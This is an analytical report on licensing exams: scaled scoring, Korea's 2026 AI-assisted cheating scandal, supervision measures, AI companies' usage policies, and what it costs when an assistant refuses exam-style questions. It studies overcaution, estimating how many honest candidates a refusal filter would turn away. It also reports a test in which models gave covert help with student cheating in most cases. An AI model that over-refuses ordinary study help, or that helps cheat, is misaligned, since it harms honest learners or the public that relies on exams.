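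In the final round, the authorities planned to pass at least 1,150 people and passed exactly 1,150 of the 4,368 who sat it, according to *올해 공인회계사 1150명 합격…합격률 26.3%로 하락* (김, 2026). That strongly suggests rank decided the last places in that round too.

Japan uses a relative scale for its CPA essay exam. A candidate's "deviation score" is usually calculated as:

score = 50 + 10 × (*x* − *m*) / *s*

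Here *x* is the candidate's mark, *m* is the group's average and *s* is the standard deviation. If everyone's mark rises by ten, *x* and *m* rise together and nobody's score changes. The pass line was 51.6 per cent in 2022, according to 公認会計士・監査審査会's *令和４年公認会計士試験（論文式試験）の合格点及び合格率等について* (2022), the official results notice. In 2025 it was 52.2 per cent, and 1,636 of 4,665 candidates passed, according to 金融庁's *令和７年公認会計士試験の合格発表の概要について* (2025). The number who pass can vary from year to year, but the candidates can't all pass by studying harder.

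The written part of the older American bar exam works in a similar way. Essays are scaled to the group's multiple-choice scores, so the average essay score won't rise even if everyone writes better essays. If one person in a group of 1,000 gains ten points on her essays, the others each lose about a hundredth of a point. A loss that small will almost never turn a pass into a fail. Multiple-choice scores can still rise for everyone.

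IELTS has no quota, so a nurse who reaches her regulator's minimum score doesn't take a place from another nurse. But Canada's Express Entry system ranks skilled workers by points and invites a limited number in each round. Under the 2025 points table, a single applicant who moved from level 8 to level 9 in all four English skills gained at least 32 points. On IELTS, that means scoring about half a band higher in each skill. If the extra points move her into the top 1,000 in a round with 1,000 invitations, someone else has to wait for a later round.

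### Step 1 and the contest for residency posts

The USMLE has fixed pass marks, but hospitals have a limited number of residency posts and use the scores to rank applicants. About 52,500 people registered for the 2025 match, which assigns new doctors to about 43,200 posts. A higher score can win a post from another applicant even if both passed easily.

Pass rates on USMLE Step 1 fell after the exam became pass/fail in January 2022. According to USMLE, about 96 per cent of first-time candidates from American and Canadian MD schools passed in 2021, and about 93 per cent in 2022. Among first-time candidates from schools elsewhere, the rate fell from about 82 to 74 per cent. Students may have prepared less because extra marks no longer counted, but USMLE also raised the pass mark from 194 to 196 at the same time, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the fall came from less preparation.

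Step 2 CK, the clinical knowledge exam, still has a three-digit score and has become more important in residency applications, according to Blueprint Prep's *The Step 2 Passing Score Just Increased. What Does This Mean for You?*. iatroX's *USMLE Step 2 CK in 2026* advises applicants to aim for 5 to 10 points above the average score of those who matched in their specialty. Both are commercial exam-preparation sites with an interest in making the score seem important, but it makes sense that programme directors who lost one numerical score would rely more on the other.

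If every applicant followed iatroX's advice and succeeded, average scores would rise by 5 to 10 points, but hospitals would have the same number of posts. So the Step 1 change seems to have moved much of the competition to Step 2. That may still be an improvement, because Step 2 tests clinical knowledge, which is closer to what residents do at work, and the study of heart patients in Pennsylvania linked higher Step 2 scores to fewer deaths. However, a student who has a bad day on Step 2 can no longer point to a good Step 1 score.

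### Whether better preparation raises the pass mark

A fixed standard can still change over time. USMLE typically reviews the pass mark for each Step every three to four years (USMLE, 2025). In June 2025 its management committee raised the Step 2 CK pass mark from 214 to 218, according to *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025). The committee considered recommendations from panels of doctors and educators, surveys of groups such as residency directors and examinees, trends in examinees' performance, and the precision of the scores.

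iatroX reports that the mark had already risen from 209 to 214 in July 2022, and estimates that the latest increase requires four to six more correct answers. It puts the average score at about 250. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the latest increase fails about eight more people in every 1,000.

Better preparation could contribute to such increases because the committee looks at performance trends, and because panel members may picture a stronger "barely competent" newcomer if every student they teach has done 4,000 practice questions.

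Suppose scores on our 200-question exam average 140 with a standard deviation of 15. At a pass mark of 130, about 25 per cent fail. If everyone gains ten marks from better preparation, about 9 per cent fail. If the exam body then raises the pass mark to 135, about 16 per cent fail, so candidates as a group keep some of the benefit. If it raises the pass mark to 140, a quarter fail again. If it cancelled out the gains like this at every review, the exam would in effect be ranked, with a delay of a few years.

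The delay can hurt people who didn't share in the improvement. A candidate who can't afford better preparation and still scores 132 would have passed before the review but would fail under either new passing mark.

It isn't clear that this has happened at USMLE. The committee didn't explain how much weight it gave to performance trends, and it may have concluded that doctors now need to know more. Pass marks also sometimes go down, as California's did in 2020. Even if a future review raises the pass mark, candidates taking the exam today aren't competing with each other, because one more honest pass this year doesn't stop anyone else from passing.

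### The argument that the effort is wasted

Suppose each of the 4,368 people in Korea's final CPA round had used an AI assistant to study for another 100 hours, for a total of 436,800 hours, or about 218 years of full-time work. Korea would still have gained 1,150 accountants, unless the extra study raised the number of people who met the standard above 1,150. The candidates would all have been better off agreeing not to put in the extra hours, but each would have had a good reason to do so, since the others might.

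This argument is about the number of places and leaves out what people learn. If the 1,150 new accountants know more tax law because the competition was harder, their clients benefit. Many of those who fail also benefit to some extent. 김 reports that 1,825 people scored at least 60 per cent in one or more subjects and so won't have to take those subjects next year. Others may use their accounting in jobs that don't need the licence.

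Cheap help can also improve how candidates are selected. If talented people who couldn't afford a course can now prepare properly, the ranking will depend less on money, and the same number of places may go to better accountants. This is no comfort to Ben, who lost his place to Ana, but his only claim to it was that he came third. If the exam measures something useful, clients are better off with Ana.

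The answer fails when people study things that are useful only for the exam. Someone who memorises a template for IELTS essays may gain points without getting any better at writing to a colleague. The same is true of candidates who learn obscure details only because their rivals already know the ordinary ones. Even useful material does little good if the person never uses it. More than 3,200 people failed the Korean final round in 2026, and some will eventually leave for unrelated work after years without a full salary.

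An AI assistant can reduce this waste by teaching the subject rather than exam tricks, but it can't create more places. If a country needs more accountants, its government has to raise the limit on places.

### Who passes, and who can afford to prepare

In recent years, roughly three in four first-time candidates have passed an American bar exam, compared with about three in ten repeat candidates. New York attracts many lawyers who trained abroad, and somewhat under half of its foreign-educated candidates typically pass in July, while around 85 per cent of first-time candidates from accredited American law schools do. On Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam in 2022, 74 per cent of first-time candidates from foreign schools passed, compared with fewer than half of those repeating it.

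These gaps don't measure access to preparation. Everyone who repeats an exam has failed it before, so repeaters start out weaker on average. Foreign-trained candidates may be working in a second language, and a lawyer from Brazil or France has also learned a different legal system.

Results from Korea's CPA exam suggest how much extra study time can matter. People who pass the first round can attempt the final round that year and the next. In 2026, 61.0 per cent of candidates who had passed the first round the year before passed the final round, compared with 4.7 per cent of those who had passed the first round that spring. The second-year group had much longer to study, and many could skip subjects they had already passed. But a year of full-time study costs a year's wages, so candidates whose families can support them have a large advantage.

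Exam bodies don't usually publish pass rates by income, but AccessLex's New York survey linked longer working hours to a lower chance of passing. A free or cheap AI assistant could help people with jobs more than a course with fixed class times would, because they can use it after a late shift.

There is some evidence that AI helps most where teaching is weakest. In a 2024 Stanford trial, human tutors used Tutor CoPilot, an AI tool that suggests what to say next. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were about four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was about nine points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. But these were schoolchildren with human tutors, and their situation is very different from that of a nurse studying alone with a chatbot.

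AI could also widen the gap. People who pay for a subscription may get a better model, and people with good teachers are more likely to be told to try a question before asking for the answer. The British medical students who used ChatGPT also had a question bank that their school had paid for. If some candidates use AI alongside good resources and others use only AI, everyone may improve without the gap closing.

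### Who loses when an assistant refuses

Suppose Clara and Dev each know 60 per cent of the material for our 200-question exam, where the pass mark is 130. Clara pays a tutor, who brings her up to 68 per cent, and an AI assistant then brings her to 69 per cent. Dev can't afford a tutor, but the assistant brings him up to 66 per cent. Clara now has about a 90 per cent chance of passing, and Dev has about a 65 per cent chance.

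If the assistant refuses to help either of them, Clara's chance falls to about 84 per cent and Dev's to 8 or 9 per cent. The gains in this example are invented, but Dev will lose more whenever the assistant is his only tutor and Clara has other help.

Dev might recover part of the loss by trying another assistant or using the exam body's free questions. This is easier for someone who knows which alternatives are good. Clara's tutor can also ask Clara where she got a question that the assistant treated as suspicious, and carry on if it came from a textbook.

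When places are limited, an assistant's refusal to help can benefit candidates who pay for tutoring. In the six-person exam with three places, Ben keeps his place if the assistant refuses to help Ana. If he got his 68 with a paid tutor and she had only the assistant, he passes partly because she couldn't afford a tutor.

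## Telling study from help during a live exam

While studying for a licensing exam, a candidate pastes a question into an AI assistant about which drug made a woman's tongue swell. Another candidate pastes in the same question during the exam. The assistant tells both that the answer is lisinopril. The first candidate has learned something about blood-pressure drugs, but the second has only gained a mark, and the licensing board will mistake the assistant's knowledge for the candidate's own.

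Help during an exam can distort a score far more than most leaks do. On our 200-question exam, a candidate who knows half the material and has seen 40 leaked questions has about a 7 per cent chance of passing. With an assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time, she would get about 190 marks, as would someone who had never studied.

Exam bodies and AI companies are wary of preparation help too, because a company that answers exam-style questions freely will answer some sent from exam rooms. It receives the text but can't see where the user is. When a question does come from an exam room, the company also receives live exam content that the candidate had promised to keep confidential.

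### The Korean tax accountant exam

In April 2026 a 34-year-old man surnamed Han got 159 of 160 questions right in the first round of South Korea's tax accountant exam. He then scored 663 out of 800 in the written second round, according to *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* (Jung, 2026). On 28 October the examiners announced that he had come first overall.

The two previous top scorers scored 342.5 and 327.5 in the first round. According to The Business Times' *When AI gets full marks, what is an exam worth?*, Han also got full marks in tax law, a paper in which three in four candidates fell below the cut-off. After he discussed his result in a media interview, people on online forums accused him of cheating.

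He denied it at first, but on 15 November he admitted in a written statement to the police and a video on his lawyer's YouTube channel that he had used generative AI to answer questions during both rounds. He also admitted cheating in the first round of the CPA exam. He had left a good job to start a business and was short of money, according to Gulf News' *South Korea launches probe into AI-assisted exam fraud scandal*.

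Two supervisors had been in the room. The Human Resources Development Service of Korea (HRDK), the state agency that runs the exam, apologised and said it would file a criminal complaint. The finance ministry said it would move to void his result, and the existing rules allow a five-year ban, according to EdexLive's *South Korea's AI cheating scandal*.

Police asked for an arrest warrant on 26 November, on charges that include obstruction of official duties (The Korea Times' *Police seek arrest warrant for top scorer of tax accountant exam* (2026)). A Seoul court refused it on 3 December, citing his cooperation and saying it saw no reason to think he would flee or destroy evidence (The Straits Times' *South Korea court rejects arrest request for man accused of AI-assisted cheating*). The court was deciding whether to detain him and did not rule on his guilt.

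HRDK had already caught at least eight people using AI in its exams since August 2024, in subjects from Korean cookery to crane operation, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI cheating plagued Korea's qualification exams for two years*. A court fined one of them 3 million won, about $2,250. Even so, the government had proposed cutting next year's budget for these exams from 137.5 billion won to 124.2 billion.

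On 16 November, the day after the confession, the government announced a review of all 528 national qualification exams held in 2026. According to Nam's *Korea orders retrospective review of 528 national exams after AI cheating scandal*, 37 are professional exams, such as those for tax accountants and appraisers, and 491 are technical. Officials will first screen the results for scores far above those of the past three years, large gaps between candidates ranked next to each other, shifts in pass rates and uneven marks across subjects. They will also follow up tips and suspicions on internet forums. Graders will then examine the flagged candidates' answers, and a second panel will decide whether to go to the police.

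The review was still running on 24 November, according to OhmyNews' *국가자격시험 응시생에 무작위 전화 거는 'AI 커닝' 대책*. No findings had appeared in press reports by 4 December.

The screening should find other results like Han's, but it can easily miss someone who used AI to barely pass. It will also flag honest people. If chance produces a certain gap at the top in only one exam in 100, about five of the 528 exams will have one even if nobody cheated. The graders' review of the answers therefore matters a great deal.

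In the accounting paper of the tax exam's first round, two people scored 90 or more in 2025 and 66 did in 2026. *Number of high scorers on tax exam surges 33 times*, by Hyeon, reports that Ahn Cheol-soo, an opposition lawmaker, asked whether this pointed to organised cheating. It might, but the figures alone don't establish that, because an easier paper would also produce more high scores. The average mark would help to tell the two apart.

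Suspicion spread to other exams. Strangers treated a man's perfect score on the law school admission test as proof that he had cheated with AI, which he denied. He promised to answer a new exam paper on a livestream on 19 November. Police found him in a motel that day and later confirmed his death, which they are investigating.

### Perfect scores in the health exams

The review leaves out the licensing exams for doctors, nurses and other health workers because a different agency runs them. Lee Man-hee, who chairs the parliamentary health committee, wants the government to include them. He points to a rise in perfect scores, reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Perfect scores surge in health care licensing exams amid AI cheating concerns*. In the health law section of the doctors' exam, 20 people got full marks in 2022, 103 in 2024 and 137 across two sittings in 2026. For nurses, the number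 fell from 149 in 2022 to 82 in 2024, then rose to 581 in 2026.

Perfect scores rise very quickly when a short exam gets easier. The Korean news site Pressian reports in *세무냥이·리트냥이 이어 의사냥이도?* that the average mark on the 20-question law section of the doctors' exam rose from 15.11 in 2022 to 16.61 in 2024. If every candidate had the same chance of getting each question right, the share with full marks would have risen more than sixfold, from 0.7555²⁰, or 0.37 per cent, to 0.8305²⁰, or 2.4 per cent. The actual share rose about fivefold, from 0.6 to 3.3 per cent.

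Whether perfect scores appear to have surged also depends on which years are compared. In *'의사·간호냥이' 때문에 만점자 급증? 대체로 거짓*, OhmyNews found that 2,194 nurses got perfect scores in law in 2019 and 704 did in 2023, a year missing from the chart that started the alarm. Among doctors, 281 got perfect scores in 2016 and 252 did in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 62 written subjects in the data given to parliament, 27 had more perfect scores in the latest year than in 2022, 22 had fewer and 13 had the same number.

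Nurses sit the law paper in the same session as fundamentals of nursing, where the number of perfect scores fell from 2,065 to 682 in a year. Someone cheating with AI would presumably have used it for both. SBS's *의사 국가시험 일부 과목 만점자도 7배로 늘었다* reports that the health ministry made a similar point and said three years of results from 34 exams showed no abnormal pattern. The ministry plans to check ten years of results.

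None of this proves that the health exams are free of cheating, because these totals would look much the same if five of the 581 nurses had cheated.

### What an assistant can tell from a request

Supervisors at least know that an exam is under way. An AI assistant has to guess from the request, and most of the signs that suggest a live exam also fit ordinary study:

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
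|---|---|
| A photograph of a test screen | Question banks and official practice exams run on a screen, often with a layout copied from the real exam, and a photo is quicker than retyping a long patient history |
| A running timer | The candidate is sitting a timed mock exam, as most tutors advise |
| A stream of questions with no discussion | The candidate is checking answers after a mock, or a teacher is making an answer key |
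| The exam date is today | The candidate is revising over breakfast, or has finished and is still worrying about a topic |
| The user's own words, such as "I have ten minutes left" | Someone in a mock exam has ten minutes left too |

Researchers also send questions in bulk. Ul Haq and Cabot's requests asked only for the chosen option, so they would look very much like those of a candidate in a hurry.

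If live exams are rare, several weak signs of one are still weak evidence when combined. As an invented example, suppose one exam-style request in 1,000 comes from a live exam. Suppose also that these requests are five times as likely as study requests to include a photograph, three times as likely to show a timer, four times as likely to be part of a stream of bare questions and five times as likely to give today as the exam date. If the signs are independent, a request with all four has about a 23 per cent chance of coming from a live exam (odds of 300 to 999). If the assistant refused every such request, more than three-quarters of the people it refused would be studying.

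The signs also aren't independent. A timed mock exam on a laptop produces the first three at once, so the true chance would probably be lower.

The user's words can be much stronger evidence than anything else in the table. "I have ten minutes left" could come from a practice exam or a real one, but few people would write "answer quickly before the invigilator comes back" during a mock exam at home. When the wording is unclear, the assistant can ask whether this is a practice exam. Someone who is cheating can lie, but the question is still worth asking because it takes an honest candidate only a few seconds to answer.

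### Supervision and the return to exam halls

Most of Korea's spending against AI cheating goes to the exam room. Between 25 October and 21 November, HRDK assigned 666 "AI inspectors", human supervisors who look for prohibited devices, to exams that 291,891 people sat. According to 박 (2026), in *'AI 커닝' 방지에 213억…인력 전문성·미완성 탐지기는 과제*, they caught six people. The number they missed is unknown. Each inspector covered 438 candidates on average, but 822 at the estate agents' exam.

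Parliament has added 21.3 billion won to next year's budget to prevent AI cheating and manage the exams better. The money will pay for 87,350 inspector postings, enough to put inspectors in individual rooms, and for detection equipment that is still in development. Inspectors don't need a background in AI, and they currently get an hour of training.

A candidate caught with a device has also not necessarily used it to cheat. When HRDK tightened supervision at an exam for security instructors on 21 November, it recorded six violations among 11,554 candidates (Jung (2026), in *Korea to raise ban for AI cheaters on licensing exams*). Some of the violators had only carried a device or left a phone switched on. At the national college entrance exam two days earlier, the education ministry reported 111 suspected cases involving electronic devices, but only five candidates had used one during the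 exam.

The labour ministry also wants to raise the ban for cheating in technical exams from three years to ten, and the maximum prison sentence from two years to five. For professional exams, such as the one Han sat, it plans to create criminal penalties and a uniform ban. It will also publish each exam's two highest scores, its average and the spread of marks in each section, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Cheat on a test, spend up to five years behind bars*. These figures could prevent some false alarms, since outsiders could see when a whole group had done better.

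Other exam bodies have been moving away from remote testing, in which candidates sit the exam at home while a supervisor watches through a webcam. ACCA, a global accountancy body, introduced remote exams during the pandemic and ended them in March 2026 except in special circumstances. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said methods of cheating were developing faster than the safeguards. The Law School Admission Council made test centres the norm for the LSAT from August 2026. California's bar exam also returned to exam halls after February 2025, though not because of AI cheating.

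An exam body has more control over the room at a test centre than it does through a webcam. But Han cheated in a room with two supervisors, so moving exams to test centres isn't enough to prevent cheating. It also makes exams harder to take for candidates who live far from a centre, care for someone at home or find travel difficult because of a disability. An exam body that ends remote testing should keep exceptions for them, as ACCA and the LSAT's administrator have done for some candidates.

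The alternative is to change the exam. Ahn reports in *AI cheating scandal spurs overhaul of Korea's qualification exams* that Korea's labour ministry is reviewing what its qualification exams test and how, and is considering more practical tests and interviews. The ministry promises an outline by the end of the year.

The Business Times suggests keeping a short closed-book paper and then giving each candidate an AI-drafted tax memo that contains a mistake. The candidate would find the mistake and defend the correction in front of two examiners. This tests something accountants increasingly have to do, and it is hard to fake in person.

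It would also take a lot of examiners' time. At 20 minutes each, the 4,368 people in Korea's final CPA round would need about 2,900 examiner-hours, which seems manageable for an exam of that importance. The 87,081 who sat the estate agents' exam would need about 58,000 hours, or roughly 29 years of full-time work for one examiner. A single memo also covers very little of what an accountant should know.

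### Switching off photo answers

During China's national college entrance exam in June 2025, which more than 13 million people took, several companies switched off the feature that answers questions from photographs. They included Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi chatbot. Users who sent a photo of a question during exam hours got a message that the feature was unavailable.

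A company that turns everyone down for a few hours doesn't have to guess who is cheating. This is tolerable when the exam dates are the same across the country and almost everyone preparing for the exam is sitting it at that moment. It depends on every popular service taking part, and it doesn't cover typed questions unless the companies block those too.

The American bar exam fits this model best among licensing exams, because candidates sit it on fixed dates in February and July. Even so, a suspension in July would also turn away medical students, accountants and schoolchildren. If a company blocked only questions about law, it would still refuse law students and people who had photographed a letter from their landlord.

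The idea fails for most other exams in this report. Candidates can take Step 1 on most working days of the year, so a suspension that covered every sitting would never end. Korea has 528 qualification exams. Many share dates, but a company that tried to protect them all would still have to switch off photo answers for much of the year, which would mainly hurt people studying for upcoming exams.

### What AI companies forbid

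None of the three biggest American AI companies bans exam preparation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, bar using the company's services for "academic dishonesty" but don't define the term. Getting answers during a university exam clearly counts. A licensing exam isn't obviously "academic", but the same list also bars deceit and fraud, which would cover Han's case.

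OpenAI announced the new version on 21 October, more than three weeks before the confession, so it doesn't appear to be a response to the scandal. *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) doesn't list academic dishonesty among the changes, and the phrase already appeared in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025).

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to "submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". This covers a candidate who enters Claude's answers as her own, but not one who works through a mock exam with Claude, because she isn't submitting anything. Anthropic also bans misrepresenting professional credentials. That rule plainly covers a fake licence, but it is less clear whether it covers a real one obtained by cheating.

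A user who has a model copy an exam body's leaked questions for sale could break Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules even when no exam is under way, because both companies also prohibit infringing other people's intellectual property.

Under Anthropic's rules, an organisation that uses Claude to grade a licensing or certification exam must have a qualified person review the result and must tell the candidate that AI was involved. Multiple-choice tests are exempt. The rules apply to grades that decide whether someone gets the credential, so a bar candidate can still ask Claude to mark a practice essay.

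The December 2024 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* doesn't mention exams, but it bans fraud and other deception, including passing off AI output as solely human work in order to deceive. A candidate who hands in Gemini's answers in an exam violates this ban.

All three companies forbid help during an exam and can cut off users they catch breaking their rules. The rules also give a company grounds to act when an exam body reports someone, but they don't help a model recognise a live exam.

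### Study modes and practice tests

The same companies encourage people to prepare for exams with their products. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT. It takes the user through a question in steps instead of giving the answer straight away, and it can read uploaded images of past papers, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches 'study mode' to curb AI-fuelled cheating*. Google followed with Guided Learning in Gemini, and Anthropic has a learning mode for Claude that also relies on questions and hints. In January 2026, Google began offering free practice tests in Gemini for the SAT, the American college admission test.

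Companies that invite students to photograph past papers can't sensibly treat a photograph of an exam question as a sign of cheating. Their practice tests also include timers and long runs of questions, so as these products spread, the signs in the table will be even less useful for telling whether an exam is live.

A study mode does little to prevent cheating, because the user chooses whether to turn it on. The Turkish trial of a hint-giving chatbot suggests that such a mode is better suited to candidates who want to learn but are tempted to skip ahead.

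Hints could still be a sensible default when an assistant can't tell whether an exam is live. Step 1 allows about 90 seconds a question. A candidate at home can spend five minutes working out why amlodipine is wrong and be better prepared for it, but someone in the exam room doesn't have time to do that for 280 questions.

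## Whether an assistant should refuse

An AI company could avoid helping with leaked questions by having its assistant refuse every exam-style question, or at least those that a filter flags as suspicious. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Some of the questions that candidates paste into an assistant are recalled live questions.
2. The assistant can't tell which ones.
3. Explaining recalled questions gives some people passes they don't deserve.
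4. Undeserved passes harm the public.
5. Refusing prevents this harm at an acceptable cost.

### The premises and the objections to them

Some of the questions candidates paste are almost certainly live, but they may be very rare. Suppose one candidate in 20 has a file of 40 recalled questions and every candidate studies 4,000 practice questions. Then only about one question in 2,000 is recalled. But candidates with recall files have more reason to consult an assistant about them, because question banks come with explanations, while a recall file may contain only a guessed answer. If each candidate pastes 100 practice questions, and those with files also paste all 40 recalled ones, about 2 per cent of pasted questions are recalled. These figures are invented, and an AI company couldn't replace them with real ones unless exam bodies let it check questions against their secure pools.

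An assistant can sometimes tell that a question was recalled from a real exam, because the user says where it came from or uploads a file called "Step 1 recalls, June". But users who learn that such labels trigger refusals will delete them, and the assistant will then have only the question's wording to judge by.

Models have struggled to tell AI-written text from human writing, which should be easier than telling whether an exam question is still in use. *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (2025) found that some models misjudged more than 30 per cent of the human-written texts, and that their stated confidence had no meaningful connection with their accuracy. Newer models may do better, but writing style offers some clue to who wrote a text, while the wording of an exam question doesn't show whether it is still in use.

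Explaining a recalled question can do harm even though the candidate already has it, because recall files contain wrong answers and an assistant can correct them. In the earlier example, a candidate who met 40 leaked questions on her exam and got 80 per cent of them right had about a 41 per cent chance of passing. If an assistant corrected her file and she got 95 per cent right, her chance would be about 76 per cent.

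She could also use a textbook to correct the file. The file would need about 400 leaked questions for 40 of them to appear on her exam, and checking all 400 at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours. If an assistant refused to help, she could therefore lose a lot of time, unless another assistant helped her.

The harm to the public from an undeserved pass is uncertain. The estimated extra risk from a doctor slightly below the pass mark was small, and researchers disagree about whether the bar exam prevents any misconduct. A defender of refusal can reply that small risks add up over a career. But if medical knowledge protects patients, refusing to teach honest candidates also puts patients at risk, because many will pass anyway and know less than they could have.

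### How many honest users a filter would refuse

The harm from refusing depends on how often the filter for questions recalled from real exams is wrong. Suppose 1,000 users each paste one question, and 1 per cent of the questions are recalled. A filter that catches 90 per cent of recalled questions and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others would flag nine of the ten recalled questions and 99 of the other 990. If the assistant refuses every flagged question, it refuses 11 honest users for each recalled question it catches.

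The result depends heavily on how common recalled questions are:

| Share of pasted questions that are recalled | Share of flagged questions that are recalled | Honest users refused for each recalled question caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 111 |
| 1% | 8% | 11 |
| 5% | 32% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.4 |

At 10 per cent, the filter stops as many recalled questions as innocent ones. But the two kinds of refusal don't have equal effects, so the filter's benefits and harms aren't necessarily equal at that point.

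The 200-question exam gives a rough way to compare them. Assume each user would get the pasted question wrong without an explanation and right with one. An ordinary practice question covers one of the 5,000 things worth knowing, which has a 4 per cent chance of coming up on her exam, so explaining it is worth 0.04 marks on average. A recalled question from a secure pool of 2,000 has a 10 per cent chance of coming up, so explaining it is worth 0.1 marks.

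If 1 per cent of pasted questions are recalled, then for every 100 users, the filter loses the 99 honest ones about four marks in total and denies the other one about 0.9 undeserved marks. Someone who thinks an undeserved mark is as bad as the loss of a deserved one should want this filter only if more than about 4 per cent of pasted questions are recalled. If they think an undeserved mark is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.4 per cent.

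Refused users can also go elsewhere. If everyone is equally likely to do so, these thresholds don't change, because the filter's harms and benefits shrink in proportion. But someone who has paid up to $2,000 for a recall file will probably be more persistent than someone curious about a practice question. If only one in five people with recalled questions gives up after a refusal, while half of the honest users do, the thresholds rise to about 10 per cent and 1 per cent.

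The filter in this example is also unrealistically accurate. If it relied only on wording and flagged 10 per cent of all questions regardless of origin, it would refuse 99 honest users for each recalled question it caught.

Filters can make far fewer mistakes when the text contains real evidence. Anthropic reported that four of its 2025 models refused between 0 and 0.075 per cent of harmless requests in tests concerning users' wellbeing. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.075 per cent of innocent exam questions and caught 90 per cent of recalled ones would catch about 12 recalled questions for each honest user it refused. But a recalled question may look just like a practice question, whereas a message from someone in distress often contains signs of it, so an exam filter could be this accurate only if it also used other evidence, such as what the user says about the question's source.

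### What the assistant adds

Refusing to write new practice questions from an exam's public blueprint would only prevent study, because the questions reveal nothing secret. Some may resemble questions on the real exam by chance, but the candidate can't tell which, so she has to learn the topic.

When an assistant explains a question the candidate already has, it helps the candidate understand the question and sometimes corrects the answer. This is tutoring if the question is ordinary practice material, but if it was recalled from a real exam, the explanation makes the leak more useful to one person, who could have found the same facts in a textbook.

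Filling gaps in a recalled question is different because it can improve the leak. Suppose a candidate remembers a question about a woman with a swollen tongue and a new blood-pressure tablet, but not whether she had a rash or what the other answer options were. An assistant can suggest that she had no rash and that amlodipine was an option. These are guesses, but they may be right, and they bring the recalled version closer to a usable copy of the live question. Refusing prevents some of this, and an honest student loses little, since they can learn about the drugs without knowing what the exam said.

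Compiling recalled exam questions for other people does the most damage. If one friend remembers 40 questions from a pool of 2,000, about four of them will appear on a candidate's 200-question exam. If ten people each remember 40 at random, their combined file will contain about 366 different questions, of which about 37 will appear on her exam. With 50 people, the file will contain about 1,270, and about 127 will appear. She could then pass the exam by memorising the file and guessing the rest.

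Merging 50 people's notes by hand would be tedious, because the 2,000 entries would include hundreds of duplicates with different wording and conflicting answers. An assistant could do most of this work quickly. Radiology residents compiled the exam questions they remembered without AI, so refusing wouldn't make the merger impossible, but it would withhold a lot of help from a project that could affect many candidates' scores. An assistant also tends to be able to recognize the request, since it is hard to ask for such a merger without mentioning the exam.

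### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI said in February 2025 that an earlier version was meant to cover every reason its models should refuse a request.

The October 2025 version tells models to refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if they would give the same information to someone else. When the purpose is unclear, they should usually assume the best and help. They should never ask about the purpose to decide whether to refuse. In one example, a model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks, but not for someone who says they want to build the bomb.

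Under this rule, the model should explain the exam question about the swollen tongue when a user pastes it without comment, but may have to refuse if the user adds that a friend copied it from yesterday's exam. The user who keeps quiet gets more help, which can seem perverse. OpenAI's reason for the rule is that helping after the user has revealed the purpose would implicitly endorse it. This reason applies even when the user can easily find the answer elsewhere. It isn't clear that breaking an exam body's confidentiality rules counts as "illicit" here, though, because the section on illicit behaviour doesn't mention exams.

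The ban on asking about intent also affects live exams, so a model can't ask "Is this a practice exam?" to decide whether to refuse. It could still ask whether the candidate wants a hint or a full explanation, because the answer affects how best to teach her.

Another of OpenAI's rules lets a model translate, summarise or analyse sensitive material that the user supplies, because someone who already has the text gains little extra power to do harm. But the model shouldn't invent or infer missing parts. OpenAI wrote this rule for material such as private information, so it applies to exam questions only by analogy. The analogy is good because it allows an assistant to explain a pasted question but not to reconstruct a half-remembered one.

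Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* emphasizes judgement more than rules. It tells Claude that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that being too cautious carries real risks. It also suggests imagining that 1,000 users have sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer, because the danger is so great, but can help with others even if most users mean harm, because they could do so little with the answer.

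Explaining one exam question is much closer to the harmless end of that range. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider how likely, severe and widespread the harm would be, and whether the information is freely available. Any pharmacology textbook lists tongue swelling as a possible side effect of lisinopril. A merged file of exam questions from 50 candidates isn't freely available, and it could distort hundreds of scores.

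The constitution lists wrongly judging a request harmful because of "superficial features" as a sign of excessive caution. A question format, such as a patient's age followed by four answer choices, is a superficial feature because practice questions and live exam questions share it. But the constitution also says Claude shouldn't help people violate intellectual property rights, which would rule out helping someone copy an exam body's questions to sell.

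If Claude declines part of a task, Anthropic wants it to say so instead of secretly giving a worse answer. This is particularly important in exam preparation, because an assistant that suspected a question was leaked and gave a deliberately vague explanation could mislead an honest candidate about a drug she will one day prescribe.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI expects its model to prevent all misuse. Anthropic says Claude isn't the last line of defence, and OpenAI tells its models not to enforce laws or morality. OpenAI also says that some breaches of its usage policies are hard to address through the model's behaviour, because they depend on what people do with the answer. Exam bodies have their own defences, such as retiring compromised questions and asking candidates to take validation exams.

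### What tests of models have found

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend, so we need tests to find out what the models do. A search found no published test of how often assistants refuse to help people prepare for licensing exams, although one may exist. There is no good reason to think such refusals are common. Researchers have had 60 models answer sample certification exams and three models write questions in the style of a medical board's exam. Google offers practice tests in Gemini.

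The nearest evidence is about schoolwork. In *EduZone*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests from imaginary students and teachers, written by another AI model. Each request had a harmful purpose, which the AI writing it was told not to make too obvious. In the category of student misconduct, which covered ghostwriting, fabricated results and cheating, the models did what the student secretly wanted 80.3 per cent of the time and refused outright in about 1 per cent of cases.

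Across all the risks in the study, which also included hate speech and misuse of private data, GPT-5.6 Luna gave harmful help in 11.4 per cent of cases. The figure for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller and older model that anyone can download, was 63.1 per cent. Many of the other models were also small, and the researchers switched off their step-by-step reasoning, so the results may be a poor guide to the leading assistants.

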